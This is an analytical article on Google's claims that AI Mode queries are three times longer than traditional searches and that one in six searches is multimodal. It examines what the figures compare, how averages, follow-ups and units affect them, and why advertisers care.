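# Google's claim that AI search queries are three times longer

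## What Google said and which products it was describing

On 28 October 2026 Google released an episode of *Ads Decoded*, its podcast for advertisers, in which Shivani Mohan, who runs data science and user research for Google Search, discussed how people's search habits are changing. Mohan said that query length "has increased 3x" and that "one in every six searches ...". The first figure refers to how much people write or say in each query. A multimodal search goes beyond typed text. It might be a spoken question or a photograph of a plant with a request to name it.

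Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, reported both remarks for the trade site PPC Land on 1 November and pointed out that neither included a market, a time period or a baseline for comparison. Rijo also noted that both numbers match ones Google had published in May with narrower wording, describing AI Mode, its conversational search tool, in the United States. If the podcast figures came from that May report, as Rijo thinks most likely, Mohan was repeating older measurements to advertisers in October without their qualifiers.

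### The episode and its reception

Google started *Ads Decoded* in August 2025 to put marketers in touch with the people who build its advertising products. In *We’re launching the Ads Decoded Podcast*, Google introduced the host, Ginny Marvin, as its Ads Product Liaison, with a background in paid search. Most of the recent episodes explain a product or a setting. The two before Mohan's dealt with video and image ads and with controls for budgets and bids. Mohan's episode had no product news, and Marvin opened it by telling listeners that they were leaving advertising for "the organic search world", meaning unpaid search results. At the end of the 25-minute episode, she explained what the new search habits mean for an advertiser's account, including how Google matches ads to AI answers.

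Few people watched it at first. Rijo counted 3,753 YouTube views by 31 October, on a channel with 925,000 subscribers, though that excludes people who listened on podcast apps. The trade press spread the figures further, and some reports restored the reference to AI Mode that Mohan had left out. Osmundson (2026), in *Google’s Ads Decoded Explores How AI Is Changing Search Behavior*, described the subject as "longer AI Mode queries" the day after release. On 2 November, Sostav.ru's *Google* (2026) told Russian marketers that, according to Mohan, queries in AI Mode are on average three times longer than those in traditional search, and added that Google's May figures had applied specifically to AI Mode.

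Marvin had said at the start that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's two main AI search features, would come up as "AIO" and "AIM". The conversation was plainly about AI features, so a charitable listener who follows the industry could easily have taken the remark to mean "in AI Mode".

Google's listing for the episode on the *Ads Decoded* page describes "a look under the hood at how billions of people search today" and mentions people "asking 3x longer questions", without tying the number to a product. "Billions of people" sounds like Google Search as a whole, since AI Mode has only a little over one billion monthly users. A tripling of query length across all of Google Search would be a far bigger change than a difference between two tools. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more careful at about the same time. According to Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Pichai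 said alongside the company's third-quarter results that AI Mode queries are about three times longer than traditional searches.

### What kind of evidence can produce a "3x"

According to The Org's *Shivani Mohan*, Mohan works on the consumer side of Search, not on ads; Mohan started in bicycle design, later held research posts at Meta, and moved to research for Google Search in October 2022. On the podcast, Mohan said that user-experience researchers interview people one at a time and ask why they phrase questions as they do. They also watch how people talk with a coach or mentor, to learn what people value in those conversations and bring it to Search. Mohan said the data scientists use logs of people's activity on the platform to quantify their behaviour.

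Only the logs can yield a figure such as "3x". An interviewer can find out why somebody wrote three sentences where three words used to do, but no number of interviews that a team could realistically hold will give the average length of the queries that reach Google. With logs, the calculation is simple division:

length ratio = average length of the queries in group A ÷ average length of the queries in group B

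Counting from logs also avoids the errors that arise in surveys because people remember their searches poorly. There is no particular reason to doubt that Google can do this calculation correctly.

The ratio can change with the choice of group A, group B and the unit of length. If group B is the same people's queries a year earlier, it is correct to say that query length "has increased". Group B might instead be the queries that people send to a different Google product in the same month. The ratio then describes a difference between two products, and query length need not have increased. The podcast wording that Rijo quotes fits the first kind of comparison. The May wording, which Mohan (2026) also used in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, is of the second kind.

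Google draws its figures from internal search data, so outsiders cannot check them. Google says in its May report, *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, that its AI Mode data do not appear on Google Trends, the public site for looking up the popularity of search terms.

### Why advertisers care how long a query is

Google's search advertising has long run on keywords, which are words or phrases that advertisers choose so that their ads can compete to appear on matching queries. A shop that sells running shoes might choose "trail running shoes" and tell Google how much it will pay for a visitor. When someone sends a matching query, Google holds an automatic auction among the advertisers whose keywords fit. It weighs each bid together with its own estimate of how useful the ad will be, and shows the winners with a "sponsored" label. The shop usually pays only if the searcher clicks. Google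 therefore earns more when people click on more ads or when each click costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 8% and the cost per click rose 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

Keywords suit short queries such as "trail running shoes", which more or less match the shop's keyword. Somebody who asks what to wear for a muddy fifty-kilometre race, with wide feet and $150 to spend, wants the same product but may never use that phrase. The shop can try to guess such queries in advance, but there are a great many of them, and most will occur only once. The alternative is to have Google's software match the ad to queries.

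That is why a statistic about ordinary searchers appeared on an advertising podcast. Google had been preparing advertisers for a smaller role for keywords since well before October. In an episode from Google's annual ads event earlier in the year, Marvin said keywords were "becoming just another signal of intent", no longer the main guide to what a searcher wants, according to Google's transcript. Longer queries are part of the case for that change. An advertiser deciding how far to adopt it has good reason to ask how many queries have become longer and where on Google people are entering them.

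### AI Overviews and AI Mode

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows above the links on an ordinary results page. They appear automatically for some searches made in the usual search box. More than 2.5 billion people a month see them, according to May 2026 figures from Google reported in VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box*.

AI Mode answers searches in prose, with links, and lets the searcher reply. Google opened it to all users in the United States in May 2025 and expanded it globally that October. Google says the number of queries in AI Mode, where users write at length, has more than doubled every quarter since launch.

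Each message in an AI Mode conversation counts as a separate query, and Google calls every query after the first a follow-up query. Suppose someone asks for a three-day plan for Rio with good places to eat and a few sights away from the crowds, then writes "make it cheaper", then "what if it rains?" The average length of all AI Mode queries would include the long request and both short follow-ups as three separate queries. The average would probably be higher for opening queries alone, and higher still for whole conversations.

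Google has never exactly defined "traditional search", so its meaning is less clear. It most naturally means a query typed into the ordinary search box that brings up an ordinary results page. But many of those pages now include an AI Overview, so a person can enter a query the traditional way and still get an AI-generated answer.

### One search experience

AI Overviews and AI Mode became harder to tell apart during 2026. In *Q4 earnings call*, its remarks on the results for the last quarter of 2025, Google already called the transition from one to the other "completely seamless". On 19 May, at its I/O developer conference, Google brought the two closer together. As *A new era for AI Search* explains, a person reading an AI Overview can ask a follow-up question there and go straight into AI Mode, which keeps the context of the first question. On 22 July Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings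 call*, told investors that Google had "recently brought together AI Overviews and AI Mode into one seamless Search experience".

On the same day in May, Google began to replace its single-line search box. GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) described the new box, which grows with the query and accepts pictures, videos and files. In the briefing that VentureBeat covered, Liz Reid, who runs Search, told reporters that results from the new box lead "directly to main search rather than AI mode". She reasoned that most people do not want to think about which sort of page they need.

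That is probably right about users, but it makes queries harder to count. Someone might type a twenty-word question into the new box, get a results page with an AI Overview on top, and ask a follow-up question underneath. The follow-up goes to AI Mode, where it might count as the opening query of a new session or as a follow-up to the question on the results page. Google's published definition covers queries after the first one in an active AI Mode session, which doesn't make clear which of the two applies.

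The twenty-word question is the bigger problem, and Google has not said whether it counts it as traditional search or AI search. If it counts as traditional search, long questions in the main box raise the average length of traditional searches, and the ratio between AI Mode and traditional search shrinks even though people are writing more. If it counts as AI search because an AI Overview answered it, some of the longest queries leave the traditional group, so that group's average falls and the ratio can rise even if nobody types more.

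In early November, Haynes (2026) argued in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are turning into one product. If so, a ratio between AI Mode and traditional search will mean less each quarter, since fewer searches will belong clearly to either side. The May figures are largely unaffected, because nearly all the data predates the new box and the joined-up results. Mohan gives the period as April 2025 to May 2026 in the source notes to a version of the May post for advertisers. The podcast came out five months after those changes. Google has not said whether it made a new count in the autumn, which would have been affected by them.

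## What "three times longer" compares

Mohan's podcast wording, "has increased 3x", implies that queries have tripled in length over time, whereas in May Google compared queries in AI Mode with those in traditional search. A difference in length between two products is poor evidence that queries have grown longer. Emails, for example, would still be longer than text messages if people halved the length of both.

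Google's published data support only a comparison between AI Mode and traditional search. In the May report, Google described the average AI Mode query as "triple the length of a traditional search query". To show that queries have tripled in length, Google would have to measure the average length of all queries in the same way at two dates. It has published no such pair of figures for Search as a whole or for AI Mode alone. Outsiders who have looked for a change in length in the queries that Google reports to advertisers disagree. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads data shows query length shift post-AI Mode* (2026) describes an accelerating move to longer queries, while Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, found no clear shift.

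On the podcast, Mohan might have meant that the same people write queries three times as long once they move to AI Mode, which would be a real change in behaviour. But Google compared two pools of queries, and these may come from different people. Someone who sends AI Mode 200 queries a month counts 200 times as much as someone who tries it once, so a minority of frequent users who write long queries could raise the average considerably. Google could probably check this by comparing each person's queries in the two products. It can evidently group searches by account, since it told marketers in 2025 that signed-in users aged 18 to 24 search more each day than other age groups.

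### From twice as long to three times

The figure was smaller when AI Mode was new. According to Customer Experience Dive (2025), Pichai told investors in April 2025, about a month into a public test, that AI Mode queries were twice as long as traditional ones on average. Google was then aiming the product at its most advanced users, who may not search like everyone else. In May 2025, as it began opening AI Mode to the whole United States, Google said early testers were asking queries "two to three times the length of traditional searches".

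By the following winter Google had settled on three times. In *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of a February investor call by Google's parent company, Alphabet, Pichai says AI Mode queries are "3x longer than traditional searches". The May report used "triple", and Pichai's October figure, in Kanchwala's report, was still about three times. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, from April, Pichai (2026) spoke of strong growth in AI Mode's users and usage but did not mention query length, and he gave no figure for it in July either.

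The increase from "twice" to "three times" is the closest thing in Google's statements to a change over time, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Both figures are rounded, so the ratio could have barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.6 for example, or it could have risen by more than the rounded figures suggest. The users also changed, from keen testers to the general public. And the ratio would rise if traditional queries got shorter, which could happen as people take their long questions to AI Mode. Shorter traditional queries are unlikely to explain the whole increase unless most of it came from rounding, because they would have to shrink by a third to turn a ratio of exactly two into three. AI Mode queries probably did get longer relative to traditional ones during 2025, but nobody outside Google can work out by how much.

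The ratio stayed at about three in 2026 while AI Mode grew very fast. Google reported that usage at least doubled every quarter, which makes at least a sixteenfold increase in a year. This suggests that the long queries didn't come only from people who try new tools first, because the ratio should then have fallen as everyone else arrived. Suppose that the number of AI Mode queries doubled between February and May. If all the additional ones had been as short as traditional queries, the average would have dropped from three times the traditional length to twice. Google reported "triple" in May, so the additional queries must have been long as well.

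Some of the additional queries came from people who were already using AI Mode. In February, Alphabet said that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch. But AI Mode also gained many users, and the ratio probably could not have held if they had kept typing three-word searches.

This argument assumes that Google measured the ratio afresh each time. Mohan's source note for the May length figure covers April 2025 to May 2026, so Google may have averaged all the queries from that period. Even that average would mostly reflect recent use, because query volume was doubling each quarter. The four quarters after launch would contain queries in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the latest quarter would supply 8 of every 15. The October figure has no such note, and Pichai may have been repeating the one from May.

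A steady ratio is also compatible with almost any trend in the lengths themselves. If traditional queries grew from three words to four over a year while AI Mode queries grew from nine to twelve, the ratio would still be three. It would also stay at three if all queries got shorter by the same proportion. Traditional queries may well be changing. In its 2025 article, Google said that people who use AI Overviews, which appear on the ordinary results page, start asking new types of questions, and gave the thirteen-word example "how to keep suits from wrinkling when traveling on a long haul flight".

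### The effect on all Google searches

"Three times longer" here means three times the length, so a query three times longer than a three-word query has nine words. Read strictly, the phrase would mean twelve words, the original three plus nine more, but most people who use it mean nine in total. The word "triple" in the May report confirms that meaning. Google also seems to treat the two phrasings as the same. It described early queries as two to three times "the length" of traditional ones, and in an undated article for marketers it wrote "two to three times longer" instead.

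Now let L be the average length of a traditional query and s the share of all queries that people send to AI Mode. AI Mode queries then average 3L, and the average over everything is:

overall average = (1 − s) × L + s × 3L = L × (1 + 2s)

If AI Mode has a tenth of all queries, the average query overall is 20% longer than the average traditional query. The table gives the result for other shares. Google has not published its average query length in words or AI Mode's share of queries, so the shares, the three-word starting point and the word counts in the examples that follow are illustrative.

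| AI Mode's share of all queries | Overall average if traditional queries have 3 words | Rise above the traditional average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 words | 10% |
| 10% | 3.6 words | 20% |
| 25% | 4.5 words | 50% |
| 50% | 6 words | 100% |
| 100% | 9 words | 200% |

The overall average triples only in the last row, where nobody uses traditional search. If AI Mode handled 10% of queries, those queries would have to be 21 times as long as traditional ones to triple Google's overall average.

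AI Mode's share of all searches is a guess, but Google's published figures give a sense of scale. In 2025 Google reported more than five trillion searches a year worldwide, or roughly 417 billion a month. A tenth of that is about 42 billion. AI Mode has a little over one billion monthly users, so each would have to send around 42 queries a month, which seems possible. To reach half of all searches, each would have to send about seven a day, and monthly user counts normally include people who opened the product only once. These estimates probably understate the number of queries needed per user, because total searches have grown since 2025. They are also global, whereas the May figure for query length covers only the United States.

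The formula compares the overall average with today's traditional average, not with the average of a year ago, so it doesn't show whether query length has "increased". Someone might make ten searches a week, nine of three words and one of nine words. Before AI Mode existed, all ten went into the main search box and averaged 3.6 words. Now the person takes the nine-word question to AI Mode and types everything else as before. Google can correctly report that AI Mode queries are triple the length of traditional ones, but the overall average is still 3.6 words, so query length has not increased.

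Presumably some long questions have moved to AI Mode and others are new. Google reports that shoppers often begin in traditional search and then click into AI Mode to go deeper, which suggests that people are adding long queries to their short ones. Pichai said in July that AI Mode was bringing an "incremental increase" in total queries, but didn't say how large. New queries and old searches that people now write out in full add to the rise in overall length, while queries that people would have typed word for word anyway do not. AI Mode has therefore probably caused a rise between zero and the figure in the table for its actual share.

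### The average and the typical query

"Average" normally means the mean, which is the total number of words divided by the number of queries. A few very long queries can raise the mean far above the length of most queries. Suppose nine people each send AI Mode a four-word query and a tenth person sends one of 54 words. The ten queries total 90 words, so the mean is nine. The median, the middle length when the queries are ordered from shortest to longest, is four. If traditional queries average three words, AI Mode's average is triple that, even though nine of the ten AI Mode queries are only one word longer than the traditional average.

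Fifty-four words is a lot to type into a search engine, but people can also paste text. "Summarize" is among the top five keywords that Google lists for AI Mode searches, and people most often ask it to edit things such as documents, messages and sentences. Some of those requests probably include the text itself, and a few long ones could raise the average considerably. If 99 queries average six words and one contains a pasted email that brings it to 306 words, the mean is nine, or three times the length of a three-word traditional query. Without the query containing the email, the mean would be six, or twice the length. Google has not said whether it counts pasted text or excludes extreme cases, as analysts often do with skewed data.

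Google may have used the median and called it an average. That would make the claim stronger than it looks, because at least half of AI Mode queries would be at least three times as long as the median traditional query. Google could settle this by publishing one more number.

The May report does contain one remark about the spread of lengths. Google says that it is "seeing growth in both short and long queries in AI Mode". This is less informative than it sounds, because almost every kind of query grows in a product whose volume doubles each quarter. Start again with nine queries of four words and one of 54:

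- If they become 18 short and 2 long, both kinds have doubled and the mean is still nine.
- If they become 27 short and 2 long, both kinds have grown and the mean has fallen to about 7.4.
- If they become 12 short and 4 long, both kinds have grown and the mean has risen to 16.5.

So the remark is consistent with an average query length that is rising, falling or staying the same. It does show that many people use AI Mode for short queries, and that they are doing so more often.

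The examples in the report reinforce that picture. Google illustrates the ten most popular topics with ten sample queries, on subjects such as restaurants, exam revision and kitten heels. The shortest, "What should I do with my 401k if I'm changing jobs?", has 11 words. The longest has 31, and the ten average about 22. If those were typical, a traditional query would have to average more than seven words, which is far longer than the queries in older search logs. The samples are a poor guide to what "triple" means in practice, presumably because Google chose them to show what AI Mode can do.

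### Follow-ups and split-up searches

Google has not said whether its average includes follow-up queries, which are likely to be shorter than opening ones. Including them could lower the average considerably.

Suppose that AI Mode queries average nine words and that 30% of them are two-word follow-ups. The opening queries, which make up the other 70%, must then average:

(9 − 0.3 × 2) ÷ 0.7 = 12 words

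That is four times the length of a three-word traditional query, so "triple" would understate how much people write when they start a conversation. If Google instead left follow-ups out, the nine words would describe opening queries only, and "triple" would overstate the average length of everything people type into AI Mode. That average would be 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 words, or 2.3 times the traditional length.

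Follow-ups may also be taking up a growing share of AI Mode queries. In February Alphabet said only that a "significant portion" of queries led to a follow-up. By May Google reported that follow-up queries in the United States had increased by more than 40% a month on average. At 40% a month, they would grow to about 2.7 times their number in a quarter, while Google said that AI Mode queries overall "more than doubled". The comparison isn't firm, since "more than doubled" might also mean 2.7 times.

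If follow-ups make up a rising share of queries, a steady ratio could hide growth in the length of opening queries. For example, if two-word follow-ups rose from 30% to 50% of queries over a year while the overall average stayed at nine words, the average opening query would have to grow from 12 words to 16. Google could still report "3x" even though people's first questions had become a third longer. If follow-ups are about as long as opening queries, a change in their share would have little effect on the average.

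The way people used traditional search also complicates the comparison. Google opened the 2025 article with a request for a three-day itinerary in Yellowstone National Park and said that, not long ago, such a question would have meant several smaller searches. That is a sensible account of how people used search engines, and it means that one long query can replace several short ones. If a traveller used to make three searches of three words each, for geysers, hikes and lodges, and now asks a single nine-word question, query length has tripled but the total number of words typed is the same.

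The average length of a query doesn't show whether people are telling Google more or combining what they used to type in several queries into one. Combining queries can't be the whole explanation, because it would reduce the number of queries, and Pichai said in April that queries were at an all-time high. To find out how much more people now tell Google about a single need, an analyst would have to compare the total number of words per search session in AI Mode and in traditional search. Google has published no such figures.

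### Words, characters and languages

Google has not said what unit it uses to measure query length. Words are the usual unit, but a company can as easily count characters or tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The choice can change the ratio a good deal. "Trail running shoes" has three words and 19 characters, including spaces, while "What shoes should I wear for a trail race" has nine words and 41 characters. The question is three times as long as the keyword phrase in words but only a little over twice as long in characters.

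The gap arises because full questions contain many small words that keyword searches leave out. According to Google, the most common first words in AI Mode queries are "what", "how", "I", "is" and "can". If Google counted words, part of the threefold difference comes from these small words, and the difference in detail is smaller. If it counted characters, the difference in words is probably more than threefold. The distinction matters to advertisers who want to know how much more searchers reveal about themselves.

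The comparison also depends on language. The May data cover the United States, where many people search in Spanish and other languages besides English, and Google has not said whether it included them all. Kanchwala's report gives no country for Google's October figure. Word counts are also hard to compare across languages. German speakers write many compounds as one word, and Chinese and Japanese writers do not put spaces between words, so software has to decide where each word ends. Calculating a separate ratio for each language would avoid most of this problem, but a single worldwide ratio would also reflect which countries use AI Mode most.

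Mohan's source notes to the May figures attribute the length figure to internal search data and label only the findings on planning and brainstorming as Google Trends data. Much of the report rests on Trends data, which Google cautions come from a random sample of searches and show each topic's share of the total, not the number of searches. The caution about shares therefore does not apply to query length. Google may still have used a sample to calculate length, but that would hardly matter, since a random sample of a few million queries gives a very precise average.

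The length of voice and image queries is harder to measure. A spoken query has no length in words until software transcribes it, and people may ramble or correct themselves as they talk. A photograph sent without text has no words. Google could leave such queries out, count them as zero, or count the words in its software's description of the picture. If a tenth of AI Mode queries were wordless photographs and Google counted each as zero, an overall average of nine words would mean an average of ten for the rest. Google has not said which method it used, or whether it treated voice and image searches outside AI Mode the same way.

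## What "one in six searches is multimodal" counts

Mohan's other podcast figure, that one in six searches is multimodal, depends on which searches Google counts as multimodal and on the total it divides by. Google's descriptions of both changed during 2026, while the fraction stayed close to one in six for most of the year.

### What makes a search multimodal

In its May report, Google used "multimodal" to mean "non-text" and said that people search with voice, images and video, or hold a live conversation with Search. A search can therefore be multimodal with only one kind of input, provided that the person did not type it. In AI research, the word usually implies a mix of inputs, such as a photo of a dishwasher with the typed question "why is this light flashing?"

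Some very common searches count as multimodal under the loose meaning but not the strict one. The table also shows the effect of including documents, as Pichai reportedly did in October.

| Search | Mixes kinds of input? | Uses voice or images? | Uses voice, images or documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken question | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photo with no words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photo with a typed question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
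| Uploaded document with a typed question | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Typed request for a picture | No | No | No |

Spoken questions matter most because they may account for much of the total. Google counts asking aloud when the pharmacy closes as a multimodal search, but not typing the same words, even though the two queries can be identical once software has transcribed the speech. If a person dictates the question using the microphone on a phone's keyboard instead of the one in the search box, Google receives ordinary text and may well log it as typed.

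A photo with a typed question is multimodal in the strict sense, but "non-text" is an odd label for it, since it contains text. Google probably counts such queries anyway, because in February it described the non-text queries as those "using voice or images".

Documents are the strangest case, because most of them are text. A student who pastes two pages of notes into AI Mode sends a text query, but uploading the same notes as a file makes the query multimodal under the October wording. A screenshot of the notes would have counted as an image all along.

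Google reported in May that requests to create images in AI Mode had more than tripled since the start of the year. A typed request for a logo or a cartoon involves pictures only in the answer, so it should not affect the multimodal share unless the person also uploads a picture for AI Mode to work from. Many people probably do, since photos top Google's list of the things people ask it to edit.

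The figure is also a share of queries, not of people. Suppose 90 people each type five queries, and ten people each have a spoken conversation with nine turns. That makes 450 typed queries and 90 spoken ones, so one query in six is multimodal, although only one person in ten used voice. Typed follow-ups can also lower the share. If someone photographs a plant and then types three follow-up queries about watering it, only one of the four queries is multimodal, even though the whole conversation concerns the photograph.

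### From one in six to one in five

Google has described the share in at least five ways this year.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Share | Of what | Kinds of input named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pichai's remarks to investors | Nearly 1 in 6 | AI Mode queries | Voice or images |
| May | Google's AI Mode report | More than 1 in 6 | AI Mode searches in the US | Voice, images, video, live conversation |
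| May | Mohan's blog post on the report | More than 1 in 6 | Searches in the US | Voice or images |
| October | *Ads Decoded* podcast | 1 in 6 | Searches | "Multimodal" |
| October | Pichai's investor call, according to Kanchwala | 1 in 5 | AI Mode searches | Voice, images or documents |

The omission of AI Mode began in the May report itself. The text limits the figure to AI Mode searches, but the large type beside it reads "more than 1 in 6 queries are non-text". A note at the end says that all data apply to AI Mode in the United States unless Google says otherwise. Anyone who copied only the large type would have repeated a claim about Google as a whole.

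Mohan then wrote in the blog post that more than one in six "searches in the U.S." use voice or images. This figure seems to cover more than AI Mode, because the next item in the same list specifies "the average AI Mode search". But the line above the list introduces the items as insights about AI Mode, so the figure could be read as covering only that product. The source note in Mohan's version for advertisers doesn't settle the matter, because it names no product. By October, as Rijo noted, "in the U.S." had also been dropped from the claim.

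Pichai reportedly gave investors a higher number on the day the podcast came out. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October and that Pichai posted an edited transcript of the prepared remarks. According to Kanchwala, Pichai said that one in five AI Mode searches involves voice, images or documents. The figure may be worldwide, but Kanchwala's account does not specify a country.

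The rise from one in six searches (about 16.7%) in May to one in five (20%) in October may overstate the growth. Google's May figure was "more than" one in six, so the share could already have been 18%. If voice and images stayed at 18% and documents added 2 percentage points, the October total would reach one in five without any growth in voice or image search. A change from American to worldwide data could move the share in either direction. Pichai's July remarks included no multimodal share to help fill the gap between the two figures.

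When Mohan said one in six on the podcast, he was probably repeating the May figure for AI Mode, while Pichai had a newer figure of one in five for the investor call. The podcast fraction matches the one in the May report, and Google had already dropped the words "AI Mode" from it once. Mohan may instead have meant all searches, of which one in six could be multimodal while the share in AI Mode was one in five.

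### Growth of 40% a month

Mohan's blog post also says that image searches are "growing over 40% month-over-month". Google's May report gives that rate for AI Mode searches with image input, counted from AI Mode's launch, which helps to show what the one-in-six figure covers.

Growth of 40% a month multiplies a quantity by 1.4 each month, and after twelve months by:

1.4¹² ≈ 57

A 57-fold rise in a year is believable for one kind of query in a new product, but not for all image searches on Google, which were common long before AI Mode. Robby Stein, a product executive for Google Search, said in July 2025 that visual searching on Google had risen 65% in a year, according to PPC Land. That is a little over 4% a month. The two rates cover different years and perhaps different countries, but those differences can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% a month and 40%. Mohan's sentence about image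 searches must therefore describe AI Mode, though it doesn't name the product, and the one-in-six figure in the same sentence very probably does too.

"Image searches" is also imprecise, since many people would take it to mean typing words into Google Images to find pictures. The report's phrase, "searches with image input", is clearer because it means that the person supplies the picture.

The growth rate doesn't show how common these searches are. Growth of 40% a month for a year could take them from 1,000 a month to 57,000, or from ten million to 570 million. Google has not published how many there were at launch or how many there are now.

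Much of the increase in image searches came from the rapid growth of AI Mode overall. If total queries exactly doubled each quarter, they rose 16-fold in a year. Image searches rose 57-fold, so their share of AI Mode queries multiplied by about 3.5. A share of 0.1% at launch would have become 0.35%, which is still negligible, while a share of 4% would have become 14%, or most of the multimodal total.

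The one-in-six figure sets a rough ceiling on the share of AI Mode queries that were image searches at launch. Image searches cannot outnumber all multimodal searches, so if multimodal searches were about 17% of AI Mode queries in May, image searches were at most about 5% at launch. The ceiling is somewhat higher if AI Mode queries more than doubled each quarter, as Google says they did, because the image share would then have grown by a smaller factor.

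The February and May figures also allow a guess at the balance between voice and images, for which Google gives no breakdown. Over three months, growth of 40% a month multiplies image searches by 2.7. If AI Mode queries doubled in the same period, the image share rose by more than a third. Yet the multimodal share barely moved, from "nearly" to "more than" one in six. Say that it went from 16% to 17%:

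- If voice kept the same share throughout, images supplied the whole extra point. They would have been only about 3% of AI Mode queries in February, and voice about 13%.
- If images and voice each had 8% in February, images would have reached 11% by May and voice would have fallen to 6%.

So either most multimodal searches in AI Mode were spoken, or voice was losing share to images quite quickly. This inference is rough because Google didn't specify a country for its February figure, and if 40% is an average since launch, growth may have slowed by the spring. But it is a reason to doubt that most of the one in six came from people pointing cameras at things.

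### The share of all Google searches

If the figure describes AI Mode, converting it to a share of all Google searches requires knowing AI Mode's share of those searches, which is unpublished. If that share were 12%, for example, multimodal AI Mode searches would make up one sixth of it, or 2% of all Google searches.

That isn't the multimodal share of all searches, because people also speak and use pictures outside AI Mode. If r is the multimodal share of those other searches, then:

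multimodal share of all searches = 12% × 1/6 + 88% × r = 2% + 0.88r

If r, the multimodal share of searches outside AI Mode, is 5%, the overall share is 6.4%. If r is 20%, the overall share is 19.6%, and the podcast's "one in six" is too low. "One in six" is exactly right for all searches only if people use voice and images as often outside AI Mode as in it. The overall share depends mostly on r because AI Mode accounts for only 12% of searches.

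According to Kanchwala, Pichai said in October that Google handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month overall. Two tools account for much of Google's visual searching. Google Lens takes a photo or a picture on the screen as the query, and Circle to Search lets Android users look up something on the screen by circling it. PPC Land's article gives typical uses, such as photographing a celebrity's outfit to find similar clothes, or a geometry problem to get help with it.

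Fifty billion is 12% of Google's 2025 total of roughly 417 billion searches a month. One sixth of that total is about 70 billion, so voice searches would have to make up the other 20 billion a month for Mohan's claim to hold for all searches worldwide. That is not absurd, so the claim could be roughly true even if it began as a claim about AI Mode.

The comparison is too loose to be a test, though. The visual searches are from autumn 2026 and the total is from 2025, and Pichai told investors in October that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. If the total has reached 500 billion a month, visual searches are 10% of it, and voice would have to supply another 33 billion to reach one in six. Google may also leave some Lens searches out of its total. If so, adding them to the total would lower the visual share further.

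Both numbers are presumably worldwide, while the broad claim in Mohan's blog post concerned the United States. Android phones are less common there than in most other countries, so Americans may also use Circle to Search less. The biggest gap is the missing count of spoken searches, without which nobody outside Google can say whether 20 billion a month is far too many or far too few.

The figures for Circle to Search are less useful than the monthly count because they cover all phones and tablets on which the feature is available, whether or not the owner has ever tried it. PPC Land reported over 300 million Android devices in July 2025, and Google reported over 580 million in February 2026. Weekly use on each of 580 million devices would produce about 2.5 billion searches a month, and daily use would produce more than 17 billion. The near-doubling in seven months mostly shows that Google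 and phone makers put the feature on more devices.

Stein's 65% is a growth rate without a starting level, like the 40% for AI Mode, so it cannot give a share either.

Anyone counting visual searches also has to assign each one to a product, and Google keeps adding ways to move between products. In November, *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) described a Lens button in Google's image results that takes people to a follow-up query in an AI Overview or AI Mode. Someone might type "brass floor lamp" into Google Images, press the button on one of the pictures, and then type a question about the lamp in AI Mode. They typed both queries and never used a camera, but the second query is about a picture the button passed along. Google could reasonably log this as a visual search, a multimodal AI Mode query, both, or two text queries.

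## Why people write longer queries to an AI search tool

If AI Mode queries are three times as long as traditional search queries, people may be describing the same needs more fully or asking about different things. Google's ratio is consistent with both explanations, but older search records and a few experiments help distinguish between them.

### Why web queries were short

Early web searches were short. *Searching the Web*, by Spink, Wolfram and colleagues, studied just over a million queries that 211,063 people sent to the search engine Excite during part of 16 September 1997. Excluding repeated queries, the average query had 2.4 terms and the median had two. Fewer than 2% had more than seven. *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log*, by Silverstein, Marais and colleagues, found an average of 2.35 terms in six weeks of AltaVista queries from August and September 1998. It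 counted a quoted phrase as one term, so the average in words was slightly higher.

Excite and AltaVista worked mainly by matching words. Excite searched for the exact terms users typed and did not treat "plant" and "plants" as forms of the same word, although it had a separate method for finding related terms. An ordinary AltaVista search found pages with any of the words in the query and then ranked them. Anyone who typed a full sentence was therefore also searching for pages that contained "why", "my" and "the".

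Wordy queries remained a problem long after that. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild et al., 2023) cites research from 2008 and 2015 in which such queries often led to poor results. People learned to type only keywords, which *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir, 2024) points out is not typical of natural language.

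Spink and colleagues report that searches of professional databases at the time averaged about 7 to 15 terms, roughly three to six times the Excite figure. So a threefold gap between two search tools can arise without AI. The people who searched those databases were often professionals with more complicated questions, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap came from the tool, and the same difficulty applies to AI Mode.

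Ordinary search queries had already grown longer by the time chatbots arrived. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used records of desktop browsing from 2022 and 2023. Participants made about 33 searches a week before they took up a chatbot, and about one search in five had six or more words. In the AltaVista data, only about 16% of the queries that contained any words had more than three terms. The two samples are too different for an exact comparison, but two-word queries were clearly not the norm in "traditional search" in 2025.

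### Five explanations for the gap

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Phrasing: people put the same need into more words | Given the same task, people write longer queries to the AI tool |
| Sorting: people take the questions that need more words to AI Mode | Long queries become rarer in ordinary search, but people given the same task write equally long queries to both tools |
| Return: people bring Google questions that they used to put to chatbots | Google gets more long queries without losing any from ordinary search |
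| Speech: people talk instead of typing | Spoken queries are very long, and typed AI Mode queries are not |
| Programs: software sends long prompts | A few very long queries pull the average far above the median |

Phrasing a search as a full question can be enough to triple its length. Someone might type "orchid yellow leaves" into traditional search but ask AI Mode "Why are the leaves on my orchid turning yellow?" The question has nine words instead of three, but it adds almost nothing that could not be inferred from the keywords.

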